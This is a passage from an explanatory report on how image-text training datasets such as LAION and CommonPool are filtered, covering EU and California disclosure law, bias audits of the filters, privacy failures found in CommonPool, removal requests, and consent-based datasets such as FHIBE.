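The summary would not reveal a filter's effect on particular groups. The duty covers the content used for training, but calculating a pass rate also requires knowing what the filter rejected. A provider can complete the form without giving a similarity threshold or counting anyone. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. For example, a list of sources is enough for a photographer who needs to know whether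 a company copied from a certain website.

The rules also apply to model providers rather than dataset makers, so an organisation that publishes only a list of links, as LAION did with LAION-5B, does not have to publish a summary under Article 53.

So far, little public documentation mentions the Act. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found 1,394 that mentioned it. Most of these identified who was responsible for complying, often the user, but did not describe how anyone had complied. Developers may publish their summaries elsewhere, and a card can satisfy the law without naming it, so the count does not measure compliance.

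One change they found was that Stability AI had retired Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. This made auditors' work harder, because these models were among the last of the company's image generators to come with precise information about their training data.

### Data governance for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses filtering more directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The provider's technical documentation must explain how the data was obtained, selected and cleaned, in what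 the Act calls "datasheets".

A provider who took these duties seriously might well calculate pass rates, because a filter that removes women's pictures is an obvious source of bias. But Article 10 doesn't mention pass rates, and the technical documentation goes to the authorities on request, not to the public. Most image generators aren't high-risk systems in any case. It is also doubtful how far a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded CLIP model could examine the billions of pairs used to train that model.

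None of this applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and the rest start in 2028, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

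The same amendment makes it easier to measure bias. Calculating pass rates by race requires labeling people by race, and European data-protection law restricts the handling of such information. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment gives more companies a legal basis for using sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. It does not require anyone to calculate these rates or publish them.

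According to AKOS, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and gives developers a new reason to filter sexual content strictly. OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 2 suggests that strict filters can also remove images of women from the rest of the data. The Act does not require developers to report whether this has happened.

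### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they have made available to Californians since 2022. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of examples, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

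AB 2013 covers processing more directly than the EU's form. A developer must state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A company that used CLIP filtering should therefore have to mention it. But "we removed low-quality images to improve performance" would probably be enough, and readers couldn't learn from that whose images the company considered low-quality. The law also doesn't require a breakdown by gender, race, language or country, so the company wouldn't have to show how a filter affected any group.

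xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over the law in December 2025. It argued that the choice of training data is a trade secret, which the state can't make a company give away without compensation, and that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. The first argument has some force for a detailed list of sources, since competitors could copy it. It would be much weaker against a duty to publish pass rates, because a competitor who learns that a filter kept 29% of men's pictures and 25% of women's can't rebuild the dataset from those two numbers.

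## What should developers do when they build or use such a dataset?

Developers can find out whom their filters remove by measuring the data at every step. Only some of the recommended practices are based on experiments. In the table, "experiment" means that researchers changed the data or the filter and compared the results, "audit" means that they examined an existing dataset or model, and "argument" means that nobody has tested the practice itself.

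| Stage | Practice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | State the purpose | Argument |
| Before filtering | Keep a random sample of the raw pool | Audits, which could measure pass rates for CommonPool but not for LAION-5B |
| Filtering | Calculate pass rates by group, language and region | Audits |
| Filtering | Read what the filter discarded and justify the threshold | Experiments on what different filters do to a model, argument for the reading |
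| Release | Publish raw scores from several filters | Argument, with some support from an audit |
| After training | Test stereotypes and geographic gaps alongside accuracy | Experiments |
| Upkeep | Remove material on request, number the versions, notify holders of copies, retrain or withdraw models | Audits for the need, argument for the remedies |

### Before any filter runs

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recommends writing a purpose statement before collecting any data, setting out why the data is needed, what it should contain, and which uses are allowed. A developer who fills in a datasheet afterwards can describe whatever the software collected as if it had been planned. Andrews and colleagues also suggest having the statement peer-reviewed before collection starts, as some journals do with planned experiments.

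Later choices about a dataset are easier to judge if developers first state a specific purpose. For example, a team building a search engine for Thai shops can't justify a filter that deletes most Thai captions, but a team whose only stated goal is a "general" model could justify almost any filter.

The developer should then set aside a random sample of the raw pool, including the images, because links die. If the sample has $N$ pairs, a group makes up a share $g$ of them, and the filter keeps a share $p$ of that group, the margin of error for the group's pass rate is about

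$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{gN}}$$

A sample of a million pairs will include about 1,000 in a language that makes up 0.1% of the pool. If 20% of those pass the filter, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap. For much rarer groups, the developer can also keep every raw pair whose caption contains a listed word.

Safety filters need different treatment, because nobody should store illegal images for an audit. After removing images that match known abuse images, a developer can count how often each group appears in the remaining flagged material, keep the totals and delete the material.

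### A worked pass-rate audit

Suppose a team is building an image search engine for users in many countries. It takes 100,000 pairs from its raw sample and finds 9,000 pictures that show one person. It then applies OpenAI's CLIP with a threshold that keeps 30% of all pairs. These are the invented results:

| Caption language | Women: pictures | Women: kept | Men: pictures | Men: kept | Women's pass rate ÷ men's |
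|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 2,000 | 960 (48%) | 1.00 |
| Other | 3,000 | 480 (16%) | 3,000 | 480 (16%) | 1.00 |
| All | 4,000 | 960 (24%) | 5,000 | 1,440 (28.8%) | 0.83 |

Overall, the filter keeps pictures of women at 0.83 times the rate of pictures of men, which lowers women's share from 44% to 40%. But within each language group, it keeps both at the same rate. The overall gap arises because a larger share of the pictures of women have captions in languages other than English, and the filter keeps those pictures at a third of the rate of pictures with English captions.

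The team could add a rule that favours pictures of women, but it would have to label everyone in the full dataset, and the language gap would remain. It instead sets a separate threshold for each language group, so that 30% of the pairs in each group pass. If men and women still pass equally often within each group, the filter keeps 1,200 pictures of women and 1,500 of men. Both pass rates are 30%, and women's share is back at 44%.

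Before adopting the new thresholds, the team should ask speakers of the other languages to read some of the pairs that the old threshold discarded and the new one keeps. If most captions fit their pictures, the change is sound. If the matches look random, no CLIP score threshold will work for these languages, and the team should translate the captions before scoring them, which improved results in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Training a small model on each version of the dataset would then show how much the change lowers accuracy.

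Hong and colleagues recommend evaluating every proposed filter for bias and justifying its definition of quality. They don't say how large a gap between groups is too large, so developers have to set their own limit, preferably before they see the results.

### Labels for an audit

This audit is only possible if someone labels the people in the pictures. Andrews and colleagues object to guessing gender or race from appearance, because a wrong label can hurt the person it describes. They add that dataset makers often discard pictures on which labellers disagree, which can exclude people who don't fit a stereotype. They recommend asking people to describe themselves, letting them choose several categories or write their own answer, and asking about ancestry instead of race. Developers can't do this for a dataset collected from the web, because they have no way to ask the millions of people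 in it.

Labels also make it easier to misuse a dataset. CommonPool lists the position of each detected face so that the download software can blur it. As Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces. A column for perceived ethnicity would similarly help someone collect pictures of people from one minority.

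An audit can avoid most of this risk if the team labels only its random sample, publishes totals and deletes the individual labels. Rebalancing methods such as M4 need labels for the whole dataset, so this risk makes them harder to justify. Measuring pass rates by caption language or web address doesn't require labelling people.

Refusing to label anyone has a drawback too. Andrews and colleagues cite the warning that people who remain unseen can still be "mis-seen", and without labels a developer can't tell whether a model works poorly for them.

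### Publish the scores, not only the decisions

Birhane and colleagues want dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors and describe what different thresholds remove, so that users can choose their own thresholds. LAION-400M labelled each image "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" (not safe for work), while LAION-2B-en gave the NSFW classifier's score as a number. The researchers could therefore compare image scores with hateful captions only in LAION-2B-en.

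Raw scores are less useful if the rejected pairs are missing. Users of LAION-2B-en, for example, can raise the similarity threshold above 0.28 but can't lower it. Similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the model's scale, so developers should publish each pair's rank in the raw pool too, such as "top 20%". Someone can use scores for sexual content to find such images instead of removing them, so developers should remove the worst material before publishing the scores.

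For visual quality, Taylor and colleagues argue against any single score. They prefer measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, without implying that photorealistic pictures are better. AVA, the photo-contest collection behind most of LAION's aesthetic training data, already contains more than a single score. It includes labels for 14 photographic styles, such as motion blur and long exposure, and the full range of votes for each picture. The pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann averaged the votes for LAION's predictor, which removed the information about how much voters disagreed.

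Separate measures are better for a public release than a single score, although a single score can sort billions of images with little computation and makes methods easy to compare. Developers who publish several measures still have to combine them into a rule for deciding which images to keep, but they can state that rule openly, for instance "photorealistic and without a watermark". Each user may eventually combine the measures into one rule too, but someone building a tool for painters can leave out the photorealism condition.

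Developers should also preserve the filter's code and training data. Schuhmann said in a video that he could no longer find some of the code used to prepare the aesthetic predictor's data. The video was unlisted, and Taylor and colleagues found it by searching LAION's chat server. They located one of the predictor's three training collections only through this video.

### Test more than accuracy after training

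Birhane and colleagues criticise developers for discussing bias in a separate section of a paper while choosing their data by accuracy alone. When Google's researchers compared dataset sizes for ALIGN, for example, they measured performance only on ImageNet and COCO. Developers should test for stereotypes and geographic gaps when they compare filters and saved versions of a model, while they can still act on the results.

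In Pouget and colleagues' experiments, mixing in translated captions slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet but improved the recognition of landmarks. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would leave out the translated captions, even for a travel app that needs to recognize landmarks.

One test for stereotypes isn't enough, because the audits of "criminal" labels gave very different results with different photographs, lists of labels and model sizes. Developers should test with at least two sets of photographs and labels, on the model that people will actually use. They should also test image generators with ordinary prompts and the default settings, because prompts and settings can both change the measured bias.

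### Personal information in CommonPool

A dataset can pass all these tests and still expose people's personal information. Hong and colleagues downloaded the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool in April 2025, using the default settings. They used software to flag possible personal information, checked the flagged items by hand, and found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

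They also searched for CVs and cover letters. Of 3,634 candidate images, 805 showed a legible document that didn't look fake. The researchers confirmed 168 of these by matching at least three details, such as a job title and a university, to an online profile or news report about a person of the same name. Because the small version is a random thousandth of CommonPool, they estimate that the full pool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, since the search relied on English keywords and some people have no public profile. Some documents included the writer's race, disability, or children's birth dates.

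Face blurring, CommonPool's main privacy measure, also missed many faces. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face detector found faces in 1,445 where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers checked these and confirmed human faces in 854, which implies that CommonPool's detector missed faces in 100 to 119 million images in the full pool. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, but others were clear enough to recognise.

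The images with missed faces were also darker on average. That could mean blurring protects people with darker skin less well, but it could also be due to poor lighting, and the researchers didn't measure skin tone.

Photographs can also contain hidden data from the camera, which CommonPool's download tool extracts and stores. About 102,000 images in the small version had a location tag, and 28.6% of the tags in a sample gave precise coordinates. At these rates, the full pool would include about 29 million images with a precise location.

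Developers can reduce these risks by deleting the camera data, keeping the blurring on and searching for identity documents before training, though none of these measures is complete. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal information can make a model memorise more of what is left.

### Removing material after release

Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a tool that lets people search for their own information and ask for its removal. Few people will use it, because they have to know the dataset exists and suspect they are in it. LAION's former search page had the same weakness, and it also let strangers search for other people's information. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Maintainers would do better to take requests privately,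 search for near-copies and remove those too.

Near-copies matter because pictures get copied from one website to another. The privacy audit traced one social security number to a document on a social media account with the same name as the number's owner. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post wouldn't have removed the number from the dataset.

Websites also change their access rules. By April 2025, one site that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million pairs, asked visitors to its main page to log in. CommonPool's download tool follows instructions attached to individual images but ignores robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may copy from a website. Maintainers should recheck permissions regularly and publish each round of removals as a numbered version, so that researchers can say which version they used.

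Removing links from a dataset does not remove them from the copies people already have, and users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. In their earlier work on filtering, Hong and colleagues cite evidence that withdrawn datasets keep circulating as derived copies and still appear in peer-reviewed research. Maintainers could ask for a contact address at download and notify users of each new version. The notice should tell users to replace the whole dataset and should not list the removed links, because such a list would lead people straight to the sensitive pictures.

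Models trained on the old version may still reproduce what it contained. Researchers have extracted over a thousand near-copies of training images from image generators. Retraining after every removal request would be too expensive, so the response should depend on the harm. Illegal images are a good reason to withdraw a model at once. For a CV, developers may only need to block the model from reproducing it and leave it out of the next training run. No study has compared these options.

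### Open release or restricted access?

CommonPool and LAION's datasets are the best-studied image-text datasets because anyone could download them. Birhane and colleagues argue that a company's audit of its own data is less credible than an independent one, and that independent auditors need access to the data. Hong and colleagues add that withdrawing open datasets leaves in use similar private ones that outsiders cannot inspect.

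The privacy audit is the strongest evidence against releasing datasets openly. Because CommonPool is public, researchers could find the passports in it, but anyone else could download them too. Its makers intended it for research, but its licence allows commercial use. A stricter licence would give the makers a legal claim against a company that used the dataset commercially, though it wouldn't stop someone from copying a credit card number.

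As a compromise, a dataset's owner could keep the images and captions on a secure server, let approved auditors run tests there, and publish the totals. But the owner could turn away the most critical auditors, so an independent body should decide who gets in. Taylor and colleagues warn of a similar problem in research inside technology companies, where the need to keep access can limit criticism. Without an independent body, closing the data would remove the main way that outsiders have found its faults. Identity documents and illegal images are an exception, because auditors can report how many there are without anyone else having the pictures.

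### Asking people first

A more basic objection is that filtering can't make up for taking people's pictures without asking. Andrews and colleagues want everyone in a dataset to give informed consent and be able to withdraw it. They point out that a Creative Commons licence doesn't provide that consent, because it covers the photographer's copyright and not the privacy of the person in the photograph.

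Sony AI released a dataset built on this principle, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. It has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who were told about the risks before they agreed, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that the participants were paid, and EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that they can have their images removed.

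FHIBE is meant for testing models, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. It took three years to make, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), but it is far too small to train a model like CLIP. It has an average of about 25 people per country, so a result for one country could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and FHIBE is better suited to comparing large groups.

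Price is the main obstacle to collecting training data in this way. Andrews and colleagues report that GeoDE, the collection of everyday objects from six world regions, cost $1.08 per image. At that price, its 62,000 images cost about $67,000, and a collection the size of DataComp-1B would cost about $1.5 billion. Pictures of people would probably cost more because, unlike GeoDE's images, they contain personal information and need a system for withdrawing consent.

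Andrews and colleagues concede that their recommendations may not scale to billions of images, but they question whether datasets need to be that large. That is a fair challenge, although no one has yet trained a competitive general-purpose CLIP model only on pictures used with consent. Paying people doesn't guarantee that they consent freely. Andrews and colleagues cite a project that tried to reduce racial bias by seeking out homeless people of colour, who may have felt unable to refuse the money. For now, consent is realistic for test sets, so a developer who trains on web data can still test the model on images of people who agreed to take part.

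### What a small team can do

Birhane and colleagues observe that building a web dataset takes less work than examining it, and that researchers with little computing power often do the examining. They say LAION-2B-en needs 6.2 terabytes of storage. The full-size images must need more, since LAION kept none under 5 kilobytes, and 2.3 billion files of 5 kilobytes each would fill about 11.5 terabytes. Much of the work is also manual, such as checking thousands of possible CVs. Birhane and colleagues want funders and regulators to help provide computing power for independent auditors.

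A team using an existing dataset can start by counting the languages, identity words and websites in its table of links and captions. It can do this on an ordinary computer without downloading any images. Website counts can quickly show whether a large share of the images comes from a few sites. Taylor and colleagues found that 25 websites supplied about 36% of the images in the broadest version of LAION-Aesthetics and 52% of those in the highest-scoring version.

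The team can then download a random sample of pictures. Hong and colleagues needed only 100,000 to find the gender gap in CLIP filtering, and they have published their code. They also suggest removing every pair from websites that Cloudflare classes as unsafe, which would delete about 1% of CommonPool without anyone viewing the images. This would also remove some harmless pictures, so the team should check whose pictures those are.

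Developers should run these checks on the exact version of the dataset they plan to use, because the rate of harmful content can differ between versions. Based on the rate in LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues would have expected at most 7.1 million captions in LAION-2B-en to be flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive, but their direct estimate was at least 7.9 million.

A small team usually can't afford to retrain a large model that fails its bias tests. It can instead compare several downloadable models on its own task, fine-tune the best one on more balanced data, or use none of them for judging people. It should repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, because a short round does little to weaken the links a model has learned between gender and occupation.
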